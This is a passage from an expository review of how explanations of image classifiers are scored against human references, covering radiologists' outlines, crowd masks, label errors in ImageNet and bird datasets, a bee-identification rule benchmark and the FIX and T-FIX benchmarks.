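On CheXlocalize, class activation mapping and Grad-CAM each beat the moved box on only two of eight findings, while each of the three radiologists beat it on four to seven. The test is therefore passable, but a finding on which even radiologists cannot beat the moved box is of little use for judging heatmaps.

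Cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, is the extreme case. A box in a fixed position passed on every example of it in ChestX-ray14, a larger collection from the US National Institutes of Health. When Qiu excluded cardiomegaly, class activation mapping's average score dropped from 0.49 to 0.42.

The reference boxes in ChestX-ray14 are also weaker ground truth than CheXlocalize's outlines. A single radiologist drew each of the 984 boxes after seeing a keyword that software had extracted from the patient's report. Without a second set of boxes, we can't measure how much another radiologist would have differed. The keyword may also have encouraged the radiologist to find something to mark.

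Qiu's own method shows that a heatmap can overlap more with the labelled boxes while describing the classifier less accurately. The method multiplies the class activation map by a second map, in which a separate network marks how unusual each part of the X-ray is compared with other people's X-rays. This raised the share of boxes that met a strict overlap requirement. In a masking test, however, the combined map matched the classifier's behaviour less well than either standard method did, as expected, since the classifier never used the second network. The combined map may be useful for finding disease, but it should not rank first in a benchmark for explanations.

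### Ten lay annotators and a graded mask

An outline gives equal weight to everything inside it. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021) instead used a graded mask, which gives more weight to parts that more people marked. They used 1,000 images from PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs of everyday objects, and 100 from ImageNet. Ten Mechanical Turk workers per image drew around the areas they thought best represented a named object, such as a cat or a train. The researchers added up the ten drawings, then removed anything outside an exact outline of the object drawn by two members of their team.

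To score a heatmap, they averaged its difference from the mask over the pixels and subtracted the result from 1. Suppose a photograph of a cat divides into four equal areas. All ten workers mark the face, four mark the body and two mark the legs. One heatmap highlights only the face, another only the body:

| Area | Graded mask | Plain outline | Face heatmap | Body heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
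| Face | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Body | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Legs | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Background | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both heatmaps score 0.50 against the plain outline, because each covers one of the cat's three areas. The face heatmap scores 0.85 against the graded mask, and the body heatmap scores 0.55. The graded mask also removes the need to choose a threshold for turning the heatmap into a region.

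Mohseni and colleagues tested whether this extra detail matters, using Grad-CAM heatmaps for 100 photographs of cats and dogs. They asked 200 other workers to rate the heatmaps from 1 to 10. Scores based on the graded mask correlated at 0.428 with these ratings, compared with 0.268 for scores based on the plain outline. The researchers conclude that the graded mask better reflects what people look for in an explanation. Annotators tended to select the faces of living things, for example.

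The size of the advantage is uncertain. The paper reports a p-value of 0.002 for the larger correlation and one below 0.001 for the smaller, which is impossible if both come from the same number of observations. The two sets of scores also correlated at 0.896, so the choice of mask made little difference to how most heatmaps scored.

The ratings are also an imperfect standard. No worker rated any heatmap below 3, even when it scored below 0.3 against both masks. Workers objected more to heatmaps that missed part of the animal than to those that spilled into the background. They also rated LIME's blocky patches lower than Grad-CAM's smooth heatmaps, and the mask-based scores did not account for the difference. Agreement with these ratings is evidence that the graded mask measures plausibility, but Mohseni and colleagues state that the mask does not measure whether an explanation is faithful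 to the model.

The workers' outlines also depend on the instructions. In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, an earlier version of the benchmark, Mohseni and Ragan (2018) asked ten non-experts to outline the area most important for recognising the object, or the part without which they could not recognise it. The outlines therefore mark what a person needs to see, which may not be what a classifier needs, as the greyed-out attributes in RIVAL10 suggested.

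### Where disease shows and where people look

The radiologists' outlines show where a disease is visible, which takes training to see. In the graded masks, lay people mark the parts of a familiar object they consider most typical of it. Ten lay people can do this for a cat because it requires no expert knowledge, and their disagreement is useful because it gives the face and the legs different values in the mask. If ten lay people marked a collapsed lung, the result would mostly show which parts of an X-ray untrained people notice.

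Radiologists' eye movements are a third kind of reference. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021) found that a radiologist's gaze had a correlation score of 0.632 with that of the other radiologists, compared with 0.437 for the best heatmap method. But most of the radiologists' agreement came from looking at the centre of the image. When the measure was corrected for this, they scored only 0.028 with one another. Uncorrected gaze maps would therefore favour heatmaps that just highlight the centre.

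Some benchmarks mix these references, such as the collection of eight datasets assembled by Zhang and colleagues. For lung nodules, the reference is the area that at least half of the radiologists marked. For pancreatic tumours, a medical student drew the outlines and a radiologist corrected them. For photographs of pets and everyday objects, the outline of the whole animal or object is used in place of a human explanation. Reporting each dataset separately avoids combining agreement with specialists and agreement with object outlines in a single average.

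Scoring heatmaps against either radiologists' or lay people's outlines penalises a model for using valid evidence outside the outline. When part of a lung collapses, it can pull the windpipe and heart to one side, and radiologists look for this shift. If a network detects the collapse from the position of the windpipe, an accurate heatmap highlights the windpipe instead of the outlined tissue. Zhang and colleagues note that the evidence for a lung nodule can lie in the surrounding tissue, although their reference marks only the nodule.

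The same happens with a network that recognises trains by the rails beneath them. In Mohseni and colleagues' benchmark, the rails would have no weight in the ground truth even if all ten workers had marked them, because the researchers removed all marks outside the train. Keeping those marks would at least show which parts of the background people also consider informative.

A low score also doesn't show whether the network used valid evidence or a shortcut. Zhang and colleagues describe a nodule dataset in which every positive image has a watermark. A network could learn to detect the watermark, and a faithful heatmap would then highlight it. This heatmap and the one on the windpipe would both score zero, even though the watermark classifier is useless and the windpipe classifier is sensible. A radiologist would have to look at what each heatmap highlights outside the outline to tell them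 apart. A masking test would also show whether the network used that area.

### Predictions with no outline

An outline benchmark can score a heatmap only if the finding is there, because nobody outlines a nodule that doesn't exist. The benchmark therefore leaves out false alarms, the errors that a heatmap is supposed to expose. These errors are common. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained two networks on NIH X-rays and tested them on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the networks' reported findings were false alarms.

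For findings that were present, the results resembled those of Saporta and colleagues. On 520 findings from CheXlocalize, the peak of the Grad-CAM heatmap fell inside the outline 57.5% of the time for DenseNet-121 and 38.1% for a vision transformer, compared with 88.8% for the radiologists. These rates depend on which cases are counted. On a larger set of 827 findings from Stanford, counting only the findings each model had detected raised DenseNet-121's hit rate from 54.1% to 68.7% but lowered the transformer's from 36.8% to 15.1%.

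To include false alarms, Chapagai and colleagues needed a measure that does not require an outline of the disease. They divided the share of the heatmap that falls on the chest by the share of the image that the chest covers. If 75% of the heat falls on a chest that fills half the image, the score is 1.5. The score is only a coarse test of plausibility, since a heatmap on the wrong lung scores as well as one on the correct lung.

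If plausible heatmaps accompanied correct predictions, this score would separate real findings from false alarms. For DenseNet-121, its AUC was 0.48 at the NIH and 0.49 at Stanford, about the same as guessing. It reached 0.62 in Hanoi, but the network's confidence was a better guide there, at 0.69. Keeping only the more confident half of the reported findings in Hanoi reduced the share of false alarms from 57% to 42%, while keeping the half with the most plausible heatmaps reduced it only to 50%.

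Adding the heatmap score to a confidence-based error detector calibrated at the NIH never meaningfully improved the detector, and it made the detector worse for DenseNet-121 in Hanoi. At the NIH, more plausible heatmaps were associated with slightly more errors after accounting for confidence, while in Hanoi they were associated with fewer.

Part of the reason lies in how some networks compute their answers. DenseNet-121 averages each of its last activation maps over the image, multiplies each average by a weight and adds up the results. Averaging and adding can be done in either order, so

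class score = average over the image of the class activation map + a constant

The heatmap shows how the score is spread over the image, but it is computed from the same numbers as the score. Chapagai and colleagues therefore argue that it is not independent evidence of whether the prediction is right.

The heatmaps did pass one test of faithfulness, so a heatmap can evidently reflect a network's computation without revealing its mistakes. When the researchers replaced the network's final layer with random values, the new heatmaps had almost no correlation with the old ones, so the originals depended on what the network had learned.

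### A language model in place of radiologists

Outlines are of little use for features that have no agreed name or location. For these, some researchers now use a language model as the judge. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) used 909,873 images from CT and MRI scans to train sparse autoencoders on two existing vision models: BiomedParse, which was built for medical images, and DINOv3, which is general-purpose. MedGemma, a medical language model that accepts images, described each feature based on five images that activated it strongly, along with information such as the scan type and body part.

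A separate run of MedGemma then received the same five images with five descriptions, only one of which MedGemma had written for that feature, and ranked the descriptions by how well they fit the images. The correct description came first for 83 of 100 features from DINOv3 and 70 of 100 from BiomedParse, compared with the 20 of 100 expected from guessing.

These results show that the descriptions contain real information about the images, but the test was easy. Out of several thousand active features, it used the 100 whose top images most consistently showed the same few organs. The wrong descriptions came from other features, which may have concerned quite different parts of the body. If a feature responds only to the left kidney and MedGemma labels it "abdominal CT", that vague description still ranks first when the alternatives describe brains, knees and chests. The test also has the same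 weakness as crowd studies that show workers only a unit's top images.

Using MedGemma for both writing and judging carries the same risk as using SigLIP for both steps, since errors made in writing may recur in judging. Wesp and colleagues call their evidence "proxy-based" and name expert evaluation as a key next step.

Radiologists could take the same five-choice test with modest effort, since it covers only 200 features. The test would be harder if it used new images and the wrong descriptions named nearby organs. Even then, it would not show whether sparse autoencoders can isolate signs of disease, because the scans in this study cover only normal anatomy.

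## Look-alike animals: when non-experts make the same mistakes

Shared mistakes are hard to detect on X-rays because there is often nothing more reliable to check the radiologists' labels against. They are easier to detect in photographs of animals, because an animal belongs to one species whatever the labellers think, and a specialist or a record of where the photograph was taken can often establish which one. Several studies have used such photographs to test the assumption behind most aggregation methods, that labellers make errors independently given the true answer.

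### Fifteen species in four groups

*dopanim* (Herde, Huseljic and colleagues, 2024) contains 15,731 photographs of 15 species, chosen to form four groups of look-alikes. Twenty student assistants labelled 10,484 of the photographs, with about five annotations for each and 52,795 in all. They could split an answer between species, for instance by giving one a likelihood of 70% and another 30%.

The students were right 67.3% of the time, and most of their mistakes were between species in the same group. A majority vote raised accuracy to 80.7%, but independent errors would have allowed a larger gain. If five people were each right 67.3% of the time and their wrong answers fell at random on three look-alikes, the most popular answer would be right about 89% of the time. If their wrong answers always fell on the same look-alike, it would be right 80% of the time, which is close to the students'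 result.

The shortfall may have come from a habit common among the students, such as calling one species by the name of its more familiar relative. Dawid and Skene's method can allow for such a habit, but not for the other possible cause, which is that nearly everyone misidentified the animals in certain photographs.

Herde and colleagues also trained image classifiers on the students' answers and tested them against the reference labels:

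| Labels used for training | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 80.3% |
| All answers, with the best method for modelling individual annotators | 84.2% |
| Reference labels | 89.0% |

The better methods recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the students' mistakes. They too assume independent annotators, but they can use the photographs as well as the votes, so some of the gain may come from patterns in the images.

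The reference labels come from iNaturalist, where people post photographs of wild plants and animals and other users identify them. Herde and colleagues used only "research-grade" records, which the community has verified. The students' errors are therefore disagreements with another, much more knowledgeable crowd.

### Ten workers and one birdwatcher

Van Horn, Branson and colleagues (2015), in *Building a bird recognition app and large scale dataset with citizen scientists*, compared Mechanical Turk workers with birdwatchers recruited through the Facebook page of eBird, a website for recording bird sightings. Both groups took the same two quizzes, one on sparrows and one on shorebirds. Participants could browse example photographs of every possible species before answering, so the task did not depend on remembering names.

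The birdwatchers made between a quarter and half as many errors as the workers, and took about 8 seconds per image instead of 19. A single birdwatcher was more accurate than the majority vote of ten workers. On a quiz with 37 possible answers, that vote was wrong more than 30% of the time.

Independent errors should nearly disappear with ten votes and 37 possible species. Even if each worker were right only 40% of the time, with mistakes spread evenly over the other 36 species, the most popular answer would be right about 91% of the time. So either the workers were much less accurate than that, or they tended to choose the same wrong bird. Van Horn and colleagues concluded that simple averaging does not converge to the correct label. They doubted that a more sophisticated way of combining votes would solve the problem, but did not try one. The results from dopanim suggest that it would help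 somewhat.

When Van Horn and colleagues instead asked people to click on 11 parts of a bird, such as the beak, the two groups were equally accurate and the Mechanical Turk workers were faster. Crowd workers can therefore supply the part locations that researchers use to score heatmaps, even for birds they cannot name.

Ornithologists at Cornell University also checked the species labels of the CUB dataset and found that 494 photographs, about 4%, were mislabeled. Roughly half of these photographs showed birds from outside the dataset's 200 species, and the rest belonged under a different species in the dataset.

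Those 494 mistakes don't include the correct photographs that were wrongly left out of CUB. Its images came from Flickr searches for each species, which Mechanical Turk workers then filtered. Experts labelled the unfiltered results for 40 species and found that the workers had rejected an average of 11.6% of the correct photographs, and that difficult ones were more likely to be rejected. Stricter voting rejected even more. Requiring all five votes kept only 1,277 of 6,475 photographs, although the experts accepted 5,257. Explanations tested on CUB are therefore tested on fewer awkward views of each bird than a birdwatcher would see.

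### Why training can survive errors that testing cannot

About a fifth of the unfiltered Flickr results showed the wrong thing, but a classifier trained on all of them reached 78% accuracy, the same as one trained on the experts' selection. Van Horn and colleagues also swapped labels at random in a new dataset and found that an error rate of 5% or even 15% in the training data did little harm, while the same errors in the test data distorted the results considerably.

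Majority-vote errors in dopanim were about as common as errors in the Flickr results but did more damage, lowering the classifier's score by almost nine points. The studies used different classifiers and numbers of images, so the comparison is loose. The dopanim errors probably did more harm because a wrong label there usually names a look-alike that is also in the dataset, so the classifier is repeatedly trained on one species under another's name. Many of the mislabeled Flickr photographs may have shown something unrelated to any of the 40 species. Van Horn and colleagues suspected before their experiment that mistakes would do more damage if the wrong name was one of the available classes.

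The reassuring result about training says little about benchmarks for explanations, which use the labels as test data.

### Ferrets, goldfinches and kit foxes

More than a quarter of the classes in the standard version of ImageNet are wild animals, and its creators consulted no wildlife experts. Luccioni and Rolnick (2022), in *Bugs in the Data*, recruited 20 specialists to check the 13,450 validation images of these 269 classes. They found that 12.3% of the labels were wrong, with error rates ranging from 7% for birds to 27% for reptiles.

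The average conceals some classes that are almost entirely wrong. In 16 of the 269, at least half of the images are incorrect. The black-footed ferret is the worst at 98%, followed by the rock crab and the tailed frog at 96% each. For some of the bad classes, Luccioni and Rolnick describe what the photographs really show:

| ImageNet class | Incorrect images | What most of the incorrect images show |
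|---|---|---|
| Black-footed ferret | 98% | Domestic ferrets, photographed indoors |
| Kit fox | 92% | Young foxes of other species |
| Goldfinch (the European species) | 90% | American goldfinches |
| Centipede | 60% | Millipedes and furry caterpillars |
| Leaf beetle | 52% | Other beetles sitting on leaves |
| Crane | 22% | Herons and egrets |

Each of these errors has a cause that would affect many annotators in the same way. Black-footed ferrets are rare and nocturnal, so a web search for them mostly returns pet ferrets. "Kit" is the name of one fox species and also the word for any young fox. Ten workers who did not know this could each look carefully at a photograph and still approve the wrong animal. Luccioni and Rolnick write that none of the inaccuracies can be dismissed as random noise.

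Their estimate is probably slightly low, because most images had two or three reviewers and ties counted in favour of the existing label. One set of bird classes had only one reviewer, so nobody could outvote that person's mistakes. Agreement among the specialists was fairly good, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72.

Some of the errors come from unclear or overlapping classes rather than from failing to recognise an animal. The specialists judged 11.5% of the classes to be unclear and 11.9% to overlap with another class. For example, "tusker" is a separate class from "African elephant", although most tuskers are African elephants. One specialist concluded that whether katydids are crickets depends on where the researchers draw the boundary.

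A second expert review supports the finding about ferrets. *Bugs in the Data* counts at most two black-footed ferrets among the 50 images. Another expert relabelled the class for *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) and found only one, with domestic ferrets in 80% of the images.

### A proposed name is easy to accept

ImageNet's question to annotators made such errors more likely. The organisers searched the web for a class name, showed annotators a grid of the results and asked them to select every image that contained the named object. The annotators did not choose between names or know what the other classes were. According to *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020), this question is somewhat leading, and people tend to answer yes even when the image shows a similar class.

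They tested this on 10,000 validation images. For each image they collected about 14 possible labels, ImageNet's own plus the guesses of ten classifiers, and asked new annotators about each label separately. For nearly 40% of the images, the annotators accepted some other label at least as often as ImageNet's. Some of those images contain several objects, which can make more than one label correct. But even when annotators saw only one object, they often accepted several labels that could not all be true, sometimes as many as ten.

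Tsipras and colleagues then showed a new group of annotators the most popular labels for each image side by side and asked them to choose one for each object. These annotators settled on far fewer labels, so the wording of the question had caused part of the confusion. Researchers can easily correct that part. When testing a unit description, they could ask annotators "Which of these four ferrets is it?" instead of "Is this a black-footed ferret?"

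A better question does not help annotators who lack the knowledge to answer it. ImageNet has 24 breeds of terrier, and a person who cannot tell them apart will choose badly even from a list. Tsipras and colleagues point out that when annotators cannot correct the search results, the label depends mainly on the search engine. If the search was accurate, the labels for two breeds can be correct even though the annotators could not distinguish them. When annotators confirm nearly every label, their votes therefore provide little evidence about whether the labels are correct.

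Showing annotators a model's suggestions carries a similar risk. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled ImageNet's entire validation set with seven trained annotators, who saw a model's 20 best guesses beside each image. The guesses helped them notice objects they would otherwise have missed, but the researchers acknowledge that they may also have influenced the annotators' decisions. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), the same group reviewed images on which GPT-4o, a language model that accepts images, had disagreed with the annotators. The annotators saw the competing labels without their sources, so they could not trust a label because of where it came from. They adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own in about half of the cases.

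### How a wrong reference scores an explanation

The ferret photographs show how a shared mistake can reverse the scores of two explanations. Take the labels of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and suppose that no ferrets appear outside the class. One unit responds only to black-footed ferrets, so it fires on the one genuine photograph. Another responds only to domestic ferrets and fires on 40. Their correlations with the label "black-footed ferret" are

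√(1/50) ≈ 0.14 and √(40/50) ≈ 0.89

A benchmark would rate the second unit as an excellent detector of black-footed ferrets and the first as a poor one. With correct labels, the first would score 1 and the second about 0.

Concept labels copied from the class have the same error. European goldfinches have red faces and American goldfinches do not, so the label "red face" would be wrong for most of the 50 images in the goldfinch class.

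Human judges can cause the problem even when the dataset's labels are correct. Tsipras and colleagues note that if annotators cannot tell two dog breeds apart, a model cannot beat chance on a measure based on their judgements, even if all its answers are correct. The same limit applies to descriptions of a unit that separates the two breeds, as it did to the ibex detector.

Whether models really copy such mistakes is an empirical question, and Kisel and colleagues provide some evidence. They relabelled 625 of ImageNet's classes and compared 13 models, some trained directly on ImageNet's labels and others on different data. On images with one new label, they separated those where it agreed with the original from those where it did not:

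| Model | Accuracy where the labels agree | Accuracy where they differ |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-02, trained on ImageNet's labels | 96.4% | 26.8% |
| InternVL3.5, a general image-and-text model | 71.1% | 39.0% |

EVA-02 ranked first of the 13 models on the original labels, but twelfth on the images where those labels were wrong. InternVL3.5 ranked first on these images despite being much weaker elsewhere. If the images were simply difficult, EVA-02 should have kept its lead. It is more plausible that EVA-02 had learned the same mislabelling from its training data, much like the higher-capacity models in the study of label errors discussed earlier.

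Kisel and colleagues left out most fine-grained wildlife as too hard for their annotators, which leaves a gap in this evidence on look-alike species. The results also cover only the models' answers, not their internal units. Still, if a classifier has learned to label pet ferrets as black-footed ferrets, a faithful explanation would have to include features of domestic ferrets.

### Where skilled amateurs help

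Birdwatchers may offer a compromise between a crowd that cannot name the species and professionals who have little time. More than 500 volunteers helped Van Horn and colleagues build NABirds, a dataset of 48,562 photographs of North American birds. Professional ornithologists defined the categories and curated the images. Volunteers and Mechanical Turk workers marked the body parts.

The ornithologists split species into categories where sex, age or plumage changes a bird's appearance, so two species of hawk became six categories. A computer scientist working from a list of species names would probably not have thought to split them. Copying concept labels within these categories would avoid much of the trouble with the female cardinal.

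Volunteers work for free but are not always available. Interest in the quizzes rose sharply after the announcement and soon tapered off, although Van Horn and colleagues estimate that volunteers could still label about 100,000 bird images in a week. Recruiting volunteers also requires a partner whom their community trusts. This is realistic for birds or aircraft, but there is no comparable community of enthusiasts for pigment networks in moles.

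Amateurs also share mistakes, though on animals that are harder to tell apart. *CrypticBio* (2025) is a dataset of species that iNaturalist's users regularly misidentify, with 52,000 groups of species that look nearly identical, covering 67,000 species. Users who see a name already given to an animal are also in much the same position as ImageNet's annotators, and may confirm it because it looks about right. Community-verified labels, including those in dopanim, are least reliable for these look-alike species. A benchmark designer could use CrypticBio's list to decide which labels need a specialist.

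In many of these cases, the photograph does not contain the information needed to tell the species apart. *CrypticBio* reports that telling models where a photograph was taken substantially affected how well they identified such species. Volkov and colleagues changed one ImageNet label from Saharan horned viper to sidewinder, a North American snake that evolved a very similar appearance. They confirmed the change by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. This makes the new label more trustworthy, but a vision model given only the pixels does not have that evidence.

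Specialists cannot always identify a species from a photograph either. The two who tried to identify every bird in ImageNet's bird classes could name the exact species in only 86.8% of the images, and the expert for *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* marked some photographs in the mink class as ambiguous. If a unit is explained as separating two species, a benchmark should leave photographs in which a specialist cannot tell them apart out of the explanation's score, or count them only towards the group that includes both species.

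## Expert rules in place of image labels: bees and the FIX benchmark

An expert who can name the animal in a photograph can usually list the features that identify it. Some benchmarks use such a list, or a more general criterion from experts, to score explanations of images that no expert has labelled. This takes much less work than labelling every image, but a mistake in the list or criterion affects all the images it covers.

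### One rule for each group of bees

The bee-identification system of Mirhaji and colleagues uses four concepts and three groups of bees, with one expert rule per group:

- Bumble bees have a fuzzy body and no dense hair on the hind legs.
- Green metallic sweat bees have a green head and thorax, pollen on the hind legs, no fuzzy body and no dense hair on the hind legs.
- Hairy leg bees have a fuzzy body and dense hair on the hind legs.

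The benchmark has 600 field photographs, 100 for each of six species and 200 for each group. The system picks the rule that best fits a photograph, and its choice counts as correct if the rule belongs to the bee's group. The answer key therefore requires only each bee's species name.

To choose a rule, the system combines a classifier that predicts the group with four predictors, one per concept. Each rule gets a score, which for these three rules is

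P(predicted group | rule's group) × the product, over the rule's concepts, of P(prediction | required state) × P(required state)

The researchers estimated the conditional probabilities from the errors that the classifier and the concept predictors made on labelled photographs. P(required state) is how often the concept is present, or absent if the rule requires that. The system selects the rule with the highest score.

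Mirhaji and colleagues acknowledge that this can favour shorter rules. By their estimates, two thirds of the bees have fuzzy bodies, and each of the other concepts is present in one third. Multiplying the P(required state) terms gives 4/9 for the bumble bee rule, which has two conditions, and 2/81 for the sweat bee rule, which has four. The sweat bee rule therefore starts with one eighteenth of the bumble bee rule's weight, although both groups are equally common in the benchmark.

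### Rules chosen correctly

The researchers tested 12 pretrained vision networks. The share of photographs for which the system chose the correct rule ranged from 43.8% to 98.2%, where guessing would give 33%. These are five of the networks:

| Network | Classifier names the right group | System chooses the right rule |
|---|---|---|
| Swin-B, pretrained on the larger ImageNet-22k | 99.7% | 98.2% |
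| ConvNeXt V2-L | 99.7% | 85.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 91.2% | 87.8% |
| ResNet-152 | 84.7% | 62.8% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L, pretrained without labels | 63.3% | 43.8% |

For all 12 networks, the classifier was right more often than the chosen rule. Each group has only one rule, so a program could ignore the concepts, such as features of the bee's legs, and return the rule for whatever group the classifier predicted. The benchmark would score that program higher than the actual system on every network.

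With ConvNeXt V2-L, the system chose a rule that contradicted the classifier on 83 of the 600 photographs. The number of correct answers fell by exactly 83, so the classifier had been right on all of them. Someone would have to look at these photographs to tell whether the concept predictors made mistakes or correctly indicated that some feature was out of view.

A second benchmark in the same study avoids the problem. Its images are artificial arrangements of 16 made-up patterns, so the software that generates them records which patterns are present. Each of three classes has two rules, and only one fits a given image, so knowing the class is not enough to identify the rule. The fully pretrained ConvNeXt V2-L chose the right rule for 93.7% of these images. The version pretrained without labels chose it for only 54.0%, even though its classifier was right 94.7% of the time. That is close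 to the 47% expected from picking one of the predicted class's two rules at random.

Concept predictions also helped weak classifiers on the artificial images. ResNet-50's classifier was right for only 39.0% of the images, but the chosen rule belonged to the right class for 85.3%. On the bee images, no network's chosen rule was right more often than its classifier.

### Legs out of view

The concept predictors work only from a photograph, which may not show every feature of the bee that the rules describe. Suppose a leaf covers the hind legs of a green metallic sweat bee. The expert is still right about the species, but the photograph shows no pollen, so the rule's conditions are not all met. The requirement of no dense leg hair appears to be met, but only because the legs are hidden. This combination of a green head, no fuzz, no pollen and no leg hair fits none of the three rules. The same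 is true of 7 of the 16 possible combinations.

Pollen can also be missing when the legs are in full view, because a bee that has just left the nest may not have collected any. Mirhaji and colleagues note that visible pollen varies between photographs, and they describe the rules as specific to this task, not as general criteria for identifying species.

A hairy leg bee with hidden legs is a more difficult case, because what remains visible matches the bumble bee rule. The calculation below uses ConvNeXt V2-L's measured accuracies. It assumes that each concept predictor makes errors equally often in both directions and that the classifier's errors are split evenly between the other two groups. The classifier correctly answers "hairy leg bee", and the concept predictors correctly report a fuzzy body and no visible leg hair:

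| Evidence | Hairy leg bee rule | Bumble bee rule |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier answers "hairy leg bee" | 0.954 | 0.023 |
| Fuzzy body reported | 0.978 × 2/3 | 0.978 × 2/3 |
| No dense leg hair reported | 0.038 × 1/3 | 0.962 × 2/3 |
| Score | 0.0079 | 0.0096 |

The bumble bee rule wins, and the benchmark counts this as an error, although every prediction was right about what the photograph shows. (The sweat bee with hidden legs would keep its rule under the same assumptions, because a green head is strong evidence, but its share of the total score would fall from 99% to 87%.)

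If someone marked which photographs hide the legs, the system could leave out the prediction about leg hair for those photographs and use only how common such hair is. The hairy leg bee rule would then receive 95% of the total score. The marking would require one judgement per photograph instead of four.

The answer key has the same weakness as CUB's class-level labels, which agree with image-level labels on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. Nobody has measured this agreement for the bees. Mirhaji and colleagues state that the benchmark measures agreement with templates for each group, not whether a concept is visible in a given photograph.

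They also report several overlaps in their data. All 600 benchmark photographs are among the 8,125 used to estimate the classifier's error rates. The effect is probably small, since the 600 make up only 7% of that set and the estimate is a table with nine entries. A more serious concern is that 447 of the 600 appear, from their file names, to belong to the same observation as a training photograph. If they show the same bee from another angle, a network might recognise the individual bee or its flower. The researchers therefore do not claim that the results would hold for new observations.

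### Scoring groups of pixels

*The FIX Benchmark* (Jin, Havaldar and colleagues, 2024) uses expert knowledge to evaluate a different kind of explanation. Many explanation methods give every pixel or word an importance score, but surgeons think in terms of organs and cosmologists in terms of clusters of matter. FIX ("Features Interpretable to eXperts") measures whether a method groups pixels, words or points in time into units that an expert would recognise. It covers six datasets from cosmology, psychology and medicine, including three image datasets.

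The score for one image is

FIXScore = (1/d) × Σᵢ (average ExpertAlign of the groups that contain pixel i)

where d is the number of pixels and ExpertAlign, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how well one group fits expert knowledge. A pixel that belongs to no group counts as 0. Averaging over pixels means that a method cannot improve a perfect score by repeating a group, and that it gains by covering new parts of the image.

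Where outlines exist, ExpertAlign is the group's highest intersection over union with any outlined region. Suppose an image has 100 patches, of which the liver covers 40 and the gallbladder 20, and the remaining 40 have no label:

| Groups proposed by the method | FIXScore |
|---|---|
| Liver and gallbladder, both outlined exactly | 0.60 |
| Liver outlined exactly, nothing else | 0.40 |
| The whole image as one group | 0.40 |

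A perfect answer scores only 0.60 because the outlines leave part of the image uncovered. A single group containing the whole image overlaps the liver by 40/100, so all 100 patches receive 0.40, and this group scores as well as a perfect outline of the liver.

### Who supplied the knowledge

The three image datasets differ in what the experts contributed:

| Dataset | Images | Source of the answer key |
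|---|---|---|
| Gallbladder surgery | 1,015 | Surgeons outlined organs in every image |
| Mass maps | 110,000 | Experts helped write a criterion, which a program applies |
| Chest X-rays | 28,868 | A pretrained model outlined 14 anatomical structures |

Mass maps are simulated images of how matter is distributed in the universe. Cosmologists recognise large regions of low density, called voids, and small regions of high density, called clusters. ExpertAlign gives a group of pixels a high score if it consists purely of void or purely of cluster. The score is the group's purity multiplied by the share of its pixels that belong to a void or a cluster. If 60% of a group's pixels are void and the rest are neither, its purity is 1 and its score is 0.6.

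For the chest X-rays, Jin and colleagues could not find a dataset with both disease labels and anatomical outlines, so they used a model to draw the outlines. The expert knowledge here is that radiologists describe an X-ray by its anatomy. The score treats the model's outlines as correct, errors included. It also penalises a group that marks only the disease. A perfect outline of a nodule that covers 1% of a lung would have an overlap of 0.01 with that lung, whereas a benchmark such as CheXlocalize would give it the maximum score.

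The other three datasets use written criteria. For example, a group of words from a Reddit comment labelled for emotion scores well if the words lie close together in a standard psychological model of emotions.

### Results on the image datasets

Jin and colleagues conclude that existing methods align poorly with expert knowledge. These are some of the average scores:

| Method | Surgery | Chest X-rays | Mass maps |
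|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image as one group | 0.465 | 0.215 | 0.548 |
| Random groups | 0.108 | 0.043 | 0.551 |
| Quickshift, which joins similar neighbouring pixels | 0.266 | 0.342 | 0.549 |
| Segment Anything, a general model for outlining objects | 0.364 | 0.315 | 0.552 |
| CRAFT, which maps concepts found in a network | 0.028 | 0.118 | 0.400 |

On the surgery images, no method scored higher than treating the whole image as one group. This is because the scoring formula gives such a group a score equal to the share of the image covered by the largest labelled region, which averages 46% here. The comparison would be more informative if it reported how far each method exceeds that baseline. Quickshift and Segment Anything clearly exceed it on the chest X-rays.

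On the mass maps, all the methods except CRAFT scored between 0.548 and 0.559, and random groups did about as well as the others. Jin and colleagues suggest that this is because the maps are not natural images and because voids and clusters do not cover them completely. Another likely cause is that one structure, presumably voids, dominates the maps, so almost any group of pixels is fairly pure. The average purity of a whole map must be at least 0.548, since the score is purity multiplied by a number no greater than 1.

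A high FIXScore is evidence only of plausibility. Quickshift scored highest on the chest X-rays without using a classifier, so its groups cannot show what a classifier relies on.

### Criteria for written explanations

In *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025), members of the same group later extended the approach to explanations written by language models. Its seven tasks include mass maps and gallbladder surgery but not chest X-rays. Experts approved a list of criteria for each task; one is that patients over 65 are more susceptible to rapidly progressing sepsis.

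A language model splits an explanation into separate claims. Claims that have no basis in the input or do not help explain the prediction score 0. The model groups the remaining claims by criterion and rates each group as a complete match (1), a partial match (0.5) or no match (0). A claim in more than one group gets the highest of those groups' ratings. The final score is the average over all claims, including those that were not grouped. If an explanation has five claims, of which two match completely, one matches partly, one is irrelevant and one is invented, it scores 2.5/5, or 0.5.

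Six language models scored between 0.54 and 0.92 on the cosmology and psychology tasks and between 0.22 and 0.77 on the medical ones. Havaldar and colleagues found no consistent relationship between these scores and how often the models answered correctly, so a benchmark that checks only answers would not identify the models whose reasoning sounds like an expert's.

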